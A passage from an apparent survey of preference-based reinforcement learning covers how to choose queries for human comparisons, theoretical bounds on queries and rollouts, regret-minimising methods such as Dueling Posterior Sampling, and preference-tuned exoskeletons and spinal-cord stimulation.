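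Nadagouda and colleagues used this method to tune the controller of a simulated mobile robot. The resulting controller tracked the intended path better than those tuned with random questions or with questions found by searching a pool of candidates. Each option was a group of controller settings, so the program could score candidates without running the robot, an exception to the rule that candidates take little compute only if rollouts do. They acknowledge that a competing method in some of their other tests was not designed for their model of how people answer, which made that comparison easier to win. The robot tests do not show whether the model describes people well.

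### Teachers that make mistakes

Most studies of question selection use a simulated teacher, often one that never errs. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with imperfect simulated teachers. Each bases its answers on the true reward but departs from it in one way.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Noisy | Follows the Bradley–Terry model, so it often errs when the rewards are close |
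| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Refuses to answer if neither clip reaches a minimum reward |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the rewards are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives less weight to the earlier steps of a clip |

The short-sighted teacher gives each step 10% less weight than the one after it, so a step ten steps before the end has 35% of the weight of the last one.

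Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and a version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Wrong answers from the noisy and mistaken teachers often led to poor performance, and smoothing the labels, a standard way to make a model less sensitive to errors, did not help. But on the four-legged walking task, teachers that could skip a pair or call it equal were more useful than the perfect teacher. Forcing a choice between two bad or nearly equal clips evidently hurt performance, so people should be able to decline.

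On the four-legged robot, ensemble disagreement and predictive entropy both beat random choice. Selecting clips to cover as many different behaviours as possible was slower than random choice and no better. With 2,000 questions and the equal teacher, disagreement and entropy produced more ties than the other rules but still led to better walking, so a high share of ties does not prove that a rule is wasting questions.

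### Selected questions against random ones

Selecting questions helps on a walking robot in B-Pref but often failed to help in 2017, so the benefit may depend on how the program represents its uncertainty. Zhou and Biyik (2026) tested this in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, using five methods on 12 simulated tasks. In each run, the program started with eight answers and then chose 60 more questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs.

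Their own method, PreferenceEKF, makes information gain practical for neural networks. The formula works best with many plausible reward models, but training networks separately is slow, so an ensemble usually has about five. PreferenceEKF trains one network on the initial answers and saves 200 snapshots of its weights along the way. From these it extracts up to 200 main directions in which the weights changed, and treats every plausible reward model as a combination of these directions. It keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the 200 coordinates and updates the mean $\mu$ after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements:

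$$\mu_{\text{new}}=\mu+K(y-\hat y).$$

Here $y$ is the answer, $\hat y$ is the predicted probability, and $K$ is larger when the estimate is less certain. The update uses only the latest answer, and the program can then draw 100 reward models with little computation. Training was about five times faster than with an ensemble.

Zhou and Biyik scored each method by how well it predicted new answers over the whole course of learning. The table shows how much that score improved when the program chose questions by information gain instead of at random.

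| How the program represents uncertainty | Improvement from selection |
|---|---|
| Five separately trained networks | 0.12 |
| Bell curve around one trained network (Laplace approximation) | 0.04 |
| Random samples of the last layer's weights | 0.03 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 |
| Randomly switching off parts of one network (dropout) | −0.02 |

The differences for PreferenceEKF and dropout could be due to chance. PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble when both used selected questions, and about 0.04 higher when PreferenceEKF used random questions and the ensemble used selected ones. Learning more from each answer therefore mattered more than choosing better questions. When Zhou and Biyik selected questions by disagreement or predictive entropy instead of information gain, selection gave no advantage with either of the two best methods, PreferenceEKF and sampling the last layer.

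Better predictions also did not clearly improve behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the reward models from all five methods, the policies performed about equally well.

The simulated teacher in these tests answered according to the Bradley–Terry model, which the reward models also assumed, so information gain was calculated from an accurate model of the teacher's answers. When Zhou and Biyik switched to answers from crowd workers, selection did not beat random choice for any of the five methods. They suspect that the workers wanted different things, which would undermine methods that look for a single reward function. Selection might still help with a single careful person, but the earlier user studies don't show whether it does. The 2018 study with ten people had no comparison group, and the 2020 study compared information gain with volume removal, not with random questions.

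In control tasks, the reduction in questions compared with random choice has ranged from none to more than tenfold. The largest reduction came from Wilson and colleagues' hill-climbing car task, where the random questions compared mostly untrained policies. Gains have been smaller and less reliable when the random questions used clips from a policy that was already improving, and none of these studies has shown a gain with real human answers. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests whether selecting questions improves on random choice for language models.

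If someone answers 60 questions at four seconds each, a rule for choosing questions that halved the number needed would save only two minutes. Such a rule is therefore most useful when answers are slow or expensive, provided the program already learns well from random questions.

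## How many answers are needed if simulation is free?

Experiments show how many answers were enough on particular tasks, but they show little about how many a larger environment or a more complicated reward would require. Theorists can calculate that number under strict assumptions, and their results are most useful when queries and rollouts are counted separately.

The usual setting has $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and trajectories of $H$ steps. The reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and the person answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. The weights and the dynamics are unknown at the start. The goal is to find a policy whose expected total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, so $\varepsilon$ bounds the simple regret.

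### One question for every pair of rollouts

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, studied a program that runs two policies in each round and asks a person to compare the resulting trajectories. The program keeps a set of policies that could still be the best. From this set it picks two whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. Leaving out $H$ and logarithms, the cumulative regret after $T$ rounds is at most of order

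$$\kappa d\sqrt{T}+|S|\sqrt{|A|\,d\,T}.$$

Dividing by $T$ gives the average regret per round, which is also the expected shortfall of a policy picked at random from the run. Setting that average equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $T$ gives a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{|S|^2|A|d+\kappa^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The environment term, $|S|^2|A|d$, comes from learning the dynamics. For each of the $|S||A|$ state-action pairs, the program must estimate the probability of each of $|S|$ possible next states. The preference term, $\kappa^2d^2$, comes from learning the $d$ reward weights from noisy answers, where $\kappa$ measures how little the program can learn from an answer when one option is clearly better. The division by $\varepsilon^2$ is typical of estimation from noisy data, where halving the error takes four times as many observations.

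Every round includes a comparison, so the person has to answer enough questions to cover both terms, even though observing where an action leads requires no human judgement.

### How REGIME separates the two

*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) proposes REGIME, an algorithm that does all its exploring before asking people for any preferences.

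1. Learn the dynamics. The program explores without any reward until its estimated transition probabilities are accurate, on average, along the trajectories of every policy it might use.
2. Choose policy pairs. Using the learned dynamics, it predicts the average features of each policy. It then picks the pair whose difference in features the earlier pairs cover least, and repeats this $N$ times.
3. Roll out. It runs each chosen pair once in the real environment.
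4. Ask. People compare all $N$ pairs of trajectories in one batch.
5. Fit the reward. The program finds the weights that make the answers most probable.
6. Plan. It returns the policy with the highest predicted reward under the learned dynamics.

To measure coverage in step 2, the program keeps a matrix $\Sigma$, which starts as a multiple of the identity matrix. Each time the program picks a pair with feature difference $x$, it adds $xx^\top$ to $\Sigma$. The score of a new pair with feature difference $x$ is $\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x}$.

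Suppose the two features are distance covered and energy used, and $\Sigma$ starts as the identity matrix. After a first pair that differs by 3 in distance and 0 in energy, $\Sigma$ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal. A second pair with the same difference would score $3/\sqrt{10}\approx 0.95$. A pair that differs by 2 in energy alone would score 2, so the program picks it even though its difference is smaller.

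None of this depends on the answers, so many people can work through the batch at the same time. The designer can also reuse one set of answers to tune the fitting and planning steps. The 2016 method of Wirth and colleagues would have needed fresh answers for each new setting.

| | Pairs of rollouts | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | $(\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert d+\kappa^2d^2)/\varepsilon^2$ | $(\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert d+\kappa^2d^2)/\varepsilon^2$ |
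| REGIME | $(\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert d+\kappa^2d^2)/\varepsilon^2$ | $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ |

REGIME uses as many rollouts, but its number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the environment, because the answers only have to determine the $d$ weights. The program learns everything else by acting.

With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 20 features and a maximum total reward of 1, the environment term is $1{,}000^2\times10\times20=2\times10^8$. The preference term is about $10^4$, roughly 19,000 times smaller. Doubling the number of states would quadruple the environment term without changing the number of queries, while doubling the number of features would quadruple the queries.

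The bounds omit constants, logarithms and powers of $H$, so these figures are not label counts. The full theorem multiplies the number of queries by at least $4H^5$, among other factors. With ten-step trajectories, $\varepsilon=0.1$, and features and weights of length at most 1, its formula gives more than 400 billion queries, whereas simulated robots have learned from a few hundred. The bound is therefore useful for showing how the number of queries grows, but not for deciding how many to ask.

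The saving also depends on having a short list of features that captures what the person wants. If every state-action pair had its own unknown reward, $d$ would be 10,000 in this example, and the preference term would rise to 2.6 billion. The number of queries would then depend on the size of the environment.

### Why a wide range of rewards is so expensive

For a reward difference of $x$, the Bradley–Terry probability $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ has the slope

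$$\sigma'(x)=\sigma(x)\big(1-\sigma(x)\big)=\frac{1}{2+e^x+e^{-x}}.$$

A steep slope means that a small change in reward noticeably changes how often the person picks each option. The symbol $\kappa$ is one divided by the smallest slope that can occur. If total rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, the largest possible difference is $r_{\max}$, so

$$\kappa=2+e^{r_{\max}}+e^{-r_{\max}}.$$

For a maximum reward of 1, this is $2+e+1/e\approx5.09$. Zhan and colleagues define $\kappa$ the same way but print the result with $2r_{\max}$ in the exponents, which would make it 9.52 and the preference term 36,000. The printed formula seems to be a slip, because they later give the growth as $e^{r_{\max}}$, which matches the slope. The printed version would be right if total rewards ranged from $-r_{\max}$ to $r_{\max}$.

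| Maximum total reward | $\kappa$ | Preference term with 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 36,000 |
| 5 | 150 | 9 million |
| 10 | 22,000 | 190 billion |

Beyond a range of about 6.6, the preference term exceeds even the environment term of $2\times10^8$.

The growth is exponential because lopsided comparisons reveal almost nothing about the size of a gap. If two trajectories differ by 10, the person picks the worse one about once in 22,000 answers. If they differ by 11, the rate is about once in 60,000. Distinguishing the two cases would take tens of thousands of answers to the same question. The bound assumes that any question could be this uninformative, so it greatly overestimates the number of answers needed by a program that can find closer pairs.

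One remedy, which Zhan and colleagues also analyse, is to ask the person to compare two actions in the same state, assuming that the agent acts perfectly afterwards. The relevant range is then the most reward that a single bad action can lose. Suppose a robot earns up to 10 points on a walk but can recover from any single misstep with a loss of at most 1 point. Comparing actions reduces $\kappa$ from 22,000 to 5.1, and $\kappa^2$ by a factor of nearly 19 million.

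The advantage disappears if one action, such as a step off a cliff, can ruin the whole trajectory. The question may also be harder for a person to answer, because they have to imagine what the best policy would do next. A chess expert can judge a move this way, but few people could judge the torque on a robot's knee.

Another approach changes how theorists measure success. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), later work avoids the exponential dependence by optimising preference regret. Pacchiano and colleagues define this as the probability that the best policy would beat the policies used, minus one half. Mistaking a reward gap of 10 for a gap of 11 changes a choice probability by only 0.00003, so the program doesn't need to tell them apart. A guarantee on preference regret is therefore weaker for anyone who cares about the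 size of the reward as well as which policy wins. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) addresses the same problem for language models trained with online feedback.

### What exploring without a reward costs

REGIME relies on reward-free exploration, which means collecting enough experience to find a near-optimal policy for any reward specified later. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) traces the modern form of this idea to Jin and colleagues in 2020. Jin and colleagues' method treats each state-action pair as a temporary goal and combines the policies that reach these goals into a plan for sampling the whole environment.

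Their method needs on the order of $H^5|S|^2|A|/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, and later methods reduced $H^5$ to $H^3$. Ridel and Cohen prove that no method can do better, up to constant and logarithmic factors, if the dynamics may differ from step to step and the reward may be anything. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and ten steps, the minimum is on the order of $10^{10}/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories.

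A learner that knew the reward from the start would need only about $|S||A|H^3/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, 1,000 times fewer in this example, because it could ignore parts of the environment that don't matter for its task. The same reduction is possible if the reward comes from a known list of moderate size. Postponing every question can therefore require far more rollouts, which makes sense only if they take very little compute. The lower bound may overstate how many trajectories REGIME needs, though, since a weighted sum of 20 features is much more restricted than an arbitrary reward.

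The program can also reuse its experience for other tasks. Once it has learned the dynamics, a new task requires new answers but no further exploration, as long as its reward uses the same features.

For environments with too many states to count, Zhan and colleagues give a version of REGIME that assumes the dynamics are also linear in the features. The rollout bound then doesn't depend on the number of states either, but has in its place a term that grows at least as fast as $d^5$. The query bound stays the same.

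The bounds also leave out computation. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that finding the least-covered pair of policies, as REGIME must do in step 2, is intractable in general, even when the dynamics are known. Free simulation would not solve this, because the difficulty is in searching the possible policies.

### When greater accuracy needs no more answers

In REGIME's bound, reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 times as many answers. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, describe a setting where the bound on queries does not grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Their program also explores before collecting answers, but the questions are about rewards instead of comparisons. A person sees one action in one state and says whether the action is good or bad.

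Every true reward is either 0 or 1. The person may give wrong answers, but the chance of hearing "good" must differ from one half by more than a fixed margin $\Delta$ for every state and action. For example, if the person is always right at least 80% of the time, the margin is about 0.3. The number of queries is then of order

$$\frac{H\dim^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\dim$ measures the complexity of the person's pattern of answers and is roughly $d$ for a model with $d$ weights.

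The formula has no $\varepsilon$ because the program only has to learn whether each probability is above or below one half. If the true probability of the answer "good" is 0.8, an estimate of 0.6 is poor but still rounds to the correct reward of 1. Once every estimate is within $\Delta$ of the truth, the program has the exact reward, and only further rollouts can improve the policy.

The number of answers needed depends heavily on the margin. With 20 features and ten steps, the formula gives about 44,000 answers for a margin of 0.3 and 400,000 for a margin of 0.1, again ignoring constants. If people were evenly split about even one action, the guarantee would not apply. Comparisons rarely meet a margin condition, since some pairs of trajectories will be almost equally good.

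The program chooses questions by looking for the state and action on which two models could disagree most while still agreeing closely on everything it has already selected. Like REGIME's rule, this method doesn't use the answers, so the program can ask all its questions in one batch.

In a small simulation, Kong and Yang needed about 70 selected queries to bring the policy within 0.02 of the best, compared with about 200 unselected ones. Getting within 0.01 took about 150 queries and 2,000 environment steps. The number of queries still rose with accuracy because the bound is an upper limit on the queries needed to learn the reward exactly, and a partly correct reward can already produce a decent policy. With a fixed number of queries, raising the margin from 0.02 to 0.1 reduced the average error from 0.05 to 0.005.

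### Batches and optimal design

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use randomness to avoid REGIME's intractable search. In each round, their program draws a random set of reward weights, with more variation in the directions where its estimate is least certain. It trains a policy on those weights with any standard algorithm, and the person then compares one of the new policy's trajectories with one from the previous policy. In the version designed only to produce a good final policy, the weights are drawn without regard to the current best estimate. The agent therefore behaves badly during training, which is acceptable in a simulator.

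This version needs of order $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ queries, which has one more factor of $d$ and one fewer of $\kappa$ than REGIME's $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$. With 20 features, the values of $\kappa$ above and a maximum reward of 1, this version needs about 41,000 queries and REGIME about 10,000. With a maximum reward of 5, this version needs about 1.2 million and REGIME about 9 million. The comparison is rough because Schlaginhaufen and colleagues define $\kappa$ through limits on the weights and features, which can make it larger. In their own comparison, they use REGIME's bound for rollouts, which overstates how many queries REGIME needs. Their bound also leaves out the rollouts used in each round of policy training.

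Asking one question per round would keep a person waiting while each policy trains. A second algorithm therefore collects pairs of trajectories until they contain enough new information, then sends a batch of questions. The number of batches grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds and 20 features, the bound is fewer than 180 batches if the trajectory features have length at most 1 and the algorithm uses the settings from the paper's experiments.

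The program picks questions for a batch using optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing measurements before seeing their results. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the matrix that records the feature differences, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. In the earlier example, the matrix has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, so its determinant is 10. Another question about a distance gap of 3 would raise the determinant to 19, while a question about an energy gap of 2 would raise it to 50.

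Searching every possible batch is again infeasible, so the program adds one question at a time, always choosing the one that increases the determinant most. This greedy method achieves at least 63% of the largest possible information gain, measured by the logarithm of the determinant. The program stops early if the determinant reaches the value that asking about every collected pair once would have given.

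Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the algorithms on balancing a simulated pole on a cart, with a simulated teacher. All versions performed about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, and the version with optimal design needed by far the fewest comparisons. None used more than 150 comparisons, while ordinary reinforcement learning used the true reward 4,915,200 times.

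Keeping the number of queries low required more simulation. The preference-based program made 900 policy updates over its 30 rounds, compared with 50 for the ordinary learner. If each update used the same amount of experience, the preference-based program ran 18 times as many simulated steps, or about 88 million. This took less than three minutes on one desktop machine. At four seconds per answer, 150 comparisons would take a person ten minutes, so the extra simulation is worthwhile for this simple task.

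### Should all the questions come first?

REGIME collects all its answers before it trains a policy. Christiano and colleagues' agents did much worse when all the questions came at the start, but those questions were only about untrained behaviour. REGIME explores first, and its questions cover the ways the features of any two policies could differ. If the reward is a weighted sum of those features, the answers also apply to behaviour the agent learns later.

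A neural network that learns rewards from images has no such guarantee. It can be accurate on everything the agent explored but wrong about what the trained policy does next, and asking more questions can reveal the error. Zhan and colleagues cite PEBBLE as a practical use of their framework, but PEBBLE explores only briefly at first and keeps asking questions during training. A fairer test of asking early would give a deep learning agent a long period of reward-free exploration, then compare asking one batch of questions with spreading the same number over training.

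Even with perfect coverage, earlier answers can show which questions are worth asking next. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, criticise D-optimal design and the related G-optimal design, which minimises the largest uncertainty in any prediction. Both account for how uncertain a reward difference is, but not for whether it is already clear which option is better.

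Suppose the confidence interval for the reward difference is 1 to 5 for one pair and −0.3 to 0.5 for another. A rule based on uncertainty alone would ask about the first pair because its interval is wider, even though the person almost certainly prefers that pair's first option. Only the second pair's preference is still unclear. Zhao and Jun therefore divide the uncertainty by the estimated size of the difference, which favours pairs that are nearly tied. They report that their methods needed fewer answers than existing ones on real preference datasets and synthetic data.

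The apparent contradiction with the earlier case for easy questions comes from a difference in goals. Zhao and Jun want to predict the preferred option in every pair from a fixed set, so they have to resolve the close pairs. An agent that needs only a good policy can ignore a near-tie between two bad trajectories.

Answers about near-ties also reveal more about the exact size of the reward gap, because the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve is 0.25 when two rewards are equal and only 0.007 when they differ by 5. A program that asks everything at once cannot find these pairs, because it has no reward estimates yet. Asking in several batches makes it possible to find them while still letting people answer in parallel. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' regret-minimising version partly adapts to the answers. Each batch influences which policies the program trains next, but the rule for picking questions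 from those policies' trajectories uses only the features.

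## What changes when every trial is costly?

Minimizing the number of questions is the right goal only when practice takes little time and poses little risk. If someone has to wear the robot or receive the treatment, every trial takes their time and may hurt them. Novoseller and colleagues designed Dueling Posterior Sampling for settings like these, such as adaptive experiments and robots that work closely with people, where no reliable simulator of the person exists. They aim for low cumulative regret, whereas Wirth and colleagues and Christiano and colleagues aim to reduce the number of queries.

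### Charging for both options

In each round, the learner runs two policies for $h$ steps each, and a person says which trajectory is better. If $V^*$ is the expected total reward of the best policy and $V(\pi)$ is that of policy $\pi$, the cumulative regret after $N$ rounds is

$$R_N=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[2V^*-V(\pi_{i1})-V(\pi_{i2})\big].$$

Novoseller and colleagues measure time in environment steps, $T=2hN$. They use Bayesian regret, which averages regret over the environments that the learner's prior allows. An algorithm can therefore have low Bayesian regret and still do badly in an environment that is very unlikely under the prior.

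The formula counts both policies because the learner runs both. A patient who tries a comfortable setting and then a painful one still feels the pain, whichever they prefer. If only the preferred option counted, a learner could pair its best policy with a terrible one without penalty.

A round that runs the best policy against itself adds no regret, but if the environment has no randomness, the two trajectories are identical and the answer contains no information about the rewards. As the learner improves, its two policies become more alike and the answers less informative. Although a method that minimises queries would be wasting such questions, they are a sign of success when the goal is to minimise regret.

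### How Dueling Posterior Sampling works

The algorithm builds on posterior sampling, which Thompson proposed in 1933. The learner draws one possible version of the world from its current beliefs and acts as if that version were true. Each round of the algorithm has five steps.

1. Draw a world. The program keeps one probability distribution over the dynamics and another over the rewards, and takes a random sample from each.
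2. Plan. It computes the policy that would be best in the sampled world.
3. Draw and plan again. A fresh sample gives the other policy.
4. Run both policies and ask the person which trajectory was better.
5. Update both distributions.

Updating the dynamics mostly means counting how often each action led to each next state. The rewards are harder, because one answer covers two whole trajectories. Let $x_i$ list how many more times the second trajectory visited each state–action pair than the first did, and let $y_i$ be ½ if the person preferred the second trajectory and −½ otherwise. The estimated rewards are

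$$\hat r=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i x_ix_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_i y_ix_i,$$

where $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable when there are few answers. The matrix in brackets records which differences the learner has already compared, much like the one in REGIME. Reward samples vary most in the directions that this matrix covers least.

The program never calculates how much information a question would provide. Suppose that, given the answers so far, policy A has a 70% chance of being the best and policy B has a 30% chance. Each of the two draws in a round then picks A with probability 0.7, so the program runs A twice in 49% of rounds, A with B in 42%, and B twice in 9%. Once A's chance reaches 95%, the program runs A twice in about 90% of rounds. It tests a policy less often as that policy becomes less likely to be the best, and it never runs a policy that has no chance of being the best.

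### What the guarantee covers

Novoseller and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret eventually grows no faster than

$$|S|\sqrt{2|A|\,T\log|A|}.$$

With four times as many steps, the total loss only doubles, so the average loss per step halves. They describe this as the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning.

The proof assumes finite numbers of states and actions, trajectories of fixed length, and rewards that add up over the steps. It also replaces the Bradley–Terry model with a linear rule, in which the probability of preferring a trajectory is ½ plus the difference in total reward. Rewards must be small enough to keep this probability between 0 and 1. The result is asymptotic because the proof shows that the estimated dynamics converge to the true ones but doesn't bound how long that takes.

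The formula guarantees little for short experiments. In one of the test environments, with six states, two actions and 50-step trajectories, it comes to about $10\sqrt T$. Each round takes 100 steps and adds at most 1 to the total loss on the linear rule's scale, so the loss after $T$ steps can never exceed $T/100$. The formula falls below that limit only after a million steps, or 10,000 comparisons.

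The experiments are more encouraging, although they all use simulated teachers. Novoseller and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times in each of three environments.

| Environment | States | Actions | Steps per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 6 | 2 | 50 |
| Random environments | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Mountain Car | 100 (10 positions × 10 speeds) | 3 | Up to 500 |

RiverSwim has a small reward that is easy to find and a larger one that takes persistence to reach. Dueling Posterior Sampling clearly beat EPMC there, the earlier method that Wirth and colleagues had also used for comparison, and was competitive with an algorithm that received the true reward at every step. EPMC is a weak baseline here because it always takes some random actions and its designers did not aim to keep losses low during learning.

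In RiverSwim, most versions of the algorithm did better with slightly noisy answers than with nearly perfect ones. Novoseller and colleagues explain that nearly perfect answers made it harder for the algorithm to move on from the small reward. They also tuned each version by running it 30 times for every setting they tried. A patient could not go through that many trials, so when trials are limited, the algorithm has to work with settings chosen in advance.

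### Dueling bandits and later theory

The idea of counting both options against the learner comes from dueling bandits, a simpler problem with no states. The learner repeatedly picks two options from a fixed set and sees which one wins. In *Correlational Dueling Bandits with Application to Clinical Treatment in Large Decision Spaces*, Sui, Yue and Burdick (2017) credit the problem to a 2009 paper by Yue and Joachims on improving search engines. People rarely score search results, but their clicks show which ones they prefer.

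Research on dueling bandits usually measures preference regret, which is the probability that the best option would beat the chosen one, minus ½. The regret of both options in every round counts toward the total, and an option that always loses to the best one adds ½.

In *Human-in-the-loop*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) extended this measure to full reinforcement learning. They assume that some policy wins at least half the time against every other, but not that a reward function lies behind the person's answers. Their algorithm's regret over $K$ rounds grows in proportion to $\sqrt K$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound also depends on the trajectory length and on the complexity of the possible dynamics and preferences, but not on the number of states. Unlike the 2019 result, it holds for any finite number of rounds.

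Their algorithm chooses policies much as Pacchiano and colleagues' does, by picking informative comparisons among only those policies that might still be the best.

Chen and colleagues show that when the dynamics and preferences are linear in known features, no algorithm can do much better than theirs. Their upper and lower bounds differ only by logarithmic factors and the square root of the trajectory length. However, they acknowledge that their algorithm is computationally inefficient, so the result shows how much experience a learner needs but doesn't provide a practical method.

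They also consider running several policies in each round and asking for every pairwise comparison. This suits robotics, where a new trajectory can cost more than a label, and clinical trials that test several treatments at once. For a fixed number of rollouts, comparing $n$ at a time divides the part of the bound due to unknown preferences by $\sqrt n$. With five treatments, each round gives ten comparisons, and that part of the bound falls by a factor of about 2.2. The part due to unknown dynamics stays the same, because extra comparisons do not show where actions lead.

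### When is a terrible trial worth it?

Suppose an exoskeleton has two controllers, A and B. One is worth 1 point per trial and the other 0.8, but the designer doesn't know which is which. The designer can also exaggerate each controller, for instance by making it push much harder. The better controller is worth −8 when exaggerated and the worse one −12, so comparing the exaggerated versions also shows which original is better.

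| Pair | Chance of a correct answer | Answers for 95% confidence | Regret per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.55 | About 270 | 0.2 |
| Exaggerated A and exaggerated B | 0.98 | 1 | 22 |

The chances come from the Bradley–Terry model, with a reward difference of 0.2 for the ordinary pair and 4 for the exaggerated pair. One answer about the exaggerated pair provides 0.87 bits of information, compared with 0.007 for the ordinary pair. If the designer has a good simulator, the exaggerated question is clearly the better one to ask, because one answer replaces 270 and simulating the behavior hurts nobody.

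On a patient, asking the exaggerated question adds 2 × 1 + 8 + 12 = 22 points of regret. Running A and B together adds 0.2 points per round, so even a learner that ignores every answer accumulates only 10 points in 50 rounds. Asking the exaggerated question at the start leads to less regret than running A and B together throughout only if the patient will use the device for more than about 110 rounds.

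A learner that uses its answers can do better. It might compare A with B until one of them is nine wins ahead, then run only the leader. The comparison takes 65 rounds on average, and the leader is the better controller 86% of the time. The exaggerated question does better than this plan only after about 260 rounds.

If the learner already knows that both exaggerated versions are worse than the originals, Dueling Posterior Sampling would never ask the exaggerated question, even over 10,000 rounds, because no sample from its posterior could make either version the best policy. This protects the patient from deliberately bad trials, but it also rules out a question whose benefit to later trials would eventually outweigh the harm of asking it.

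Measuring regret by preference changes the answer again. The exaggerated versions lose to the best controller almost every time, so each adds about ½ to the regret, or 1 for the pair. The ordinary pair adds 0.05 per round. The exaggerated question now makes up for its higher regret after about 20 rounds instead of 110, because an option worth −8 adds almost the same preference regret as one worth −800. Keeping preference regret low is therefore poor protection when some trials can do serious harm.

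### Tuning exoskeletons

These methods suit robotic exoskeletons because only the wearer can say how a way of walking feels. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, used Atalante, an exoskeleton that moves the wearer's legs. Three able-bodied people each tried 20 gaits while a program searched for their preferred step length among 15 options. Afterwards, each person walked with the gaits the program had rated highest, average and lowest, without knowing which was which. All three ranked them in the order the program predicted.

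Like Dueling Posterior Sampling, the program draws a sample from its posterior distribution and runs the gait that looks best under that sample. But it has the person compare each gait with the previous one, instead of running two new gaits per question. Twenty trials therefore give 19 comparisons instead of ten. The person can also suggest an improvement, such as slightly longer steps, and the program treats the suggested gait as preferred to the one just tried.

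In simulations with 150 trials, using a fresh pair of gaits for each question led to the slowest learning. When trials are scarce, the designer should get as many answers as possible from each one. The 2016 method of Wirth and colleagues did the reverse, running ten trajectories for every question. But people had difficulty remembering more than two gaits at once, which limits how many answers each trial can provide.

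With six gait settings, the same approach becomes too slow to compute. Ten values for each setting would give a million combinations, and the program would have to update its estimates for all of them after every answer. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) solved this in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* by considering, in each round, only the gaits already tried and those along a random line through the gait that currently looks best.

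Six able-bodied people each completed 30 trials in about an hour, then compared the program's final choice with four random gaits. Four people preferred the program's choice every time, one preferred it three times and one only once. The program's choice won 20 of the 24 comparisons, and random guessing would do as well less than one time in a thousand. But beating random gaits is a fairly easy test, and the program evidently failed for one of the six people.

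Exoskeletons that only assist walking allow faster trials. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025) had eight healthy people make 12 comparisons each, walking for 20 seconds with each option and 5 seconds between the two. This took nine minutes of walking per person, whereas 12 comparisons of video clips, at four seconds per comparison, would take less than one minute. Most people later chose their learned setting over an altered version. Four of the eight did not when the researchers changed how quickly the push built up, which suggests that they were not very sensitive to that change.

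*Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tuned six settings of a hip exoskeleton for five able-bodied people. Each run used 20 comparisons and lasted about 21 minutes, including the checks at the end. People preferred the tuned setting to a random one 90.7% of the time. The program draws 90% of its candidate settings from the region that earlier answers favour and the rest from the whole range, so most trials should be reasonably comfortable.

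Liu and colleagues count both options in each comparison toward cumulative regret and prove a bound on it. With six settings, the bound grows roughly as $\sqrt{T(\log T)^7}$, where $T$ is now the number of comparisons. At 20 comparisons this is about 200, before counting the other factors, so the bound is of little use for a 21-minute session, and the evidence that the method works quickly comes from the experiment.

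They also report that people used about 15% less energy walking with the tuned exoskeleton than without it. Each test had only two or three participants. None of the tests included a standard, untuned setting, so the saving could come mostly from the assistance itself rather than from personal tuning.

### Tuning nerve and brain stimulation

Medical implants make each trial slower and mistakes more serious. Sui and colleagues worked with two paraplegic patients who had electrodes implanted over the spinal cord. Electrical stimulation can help such patients stand, but the best pattern varies between patients. The implant allows about 43 million patterns. Clinical knowledge narrowed these to between 1,000 and 10,000, still far more than anyone could test.

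Their program spreads each result to similar patterns, measuring similarity by the correlation $r$ between the electric fields. If pattern $i$ beats pattern $j$, the program credits every pattern $k$ that is similar to both with

$$\tau=\frac{r_{ik}+r_{jk}}{1+r_{ij}}\ \text{comparisons, and}\quad \tau\cdot\frac{\log r_{jk}}{\log r_{ik}+\log r_{jk}}\ \text{wins.}$$

Suppose the winner and loser have a similarity of 0.5, and a third pattern has a similarity of 0.9 to the winner and 0.5 to the loser. The program counts the third pattern as having taken part in 0.93 comparisons and won 0.81 of them, although the patient never tried it. As results accumulate, the program drops patterns that are clearly worse than the leader.

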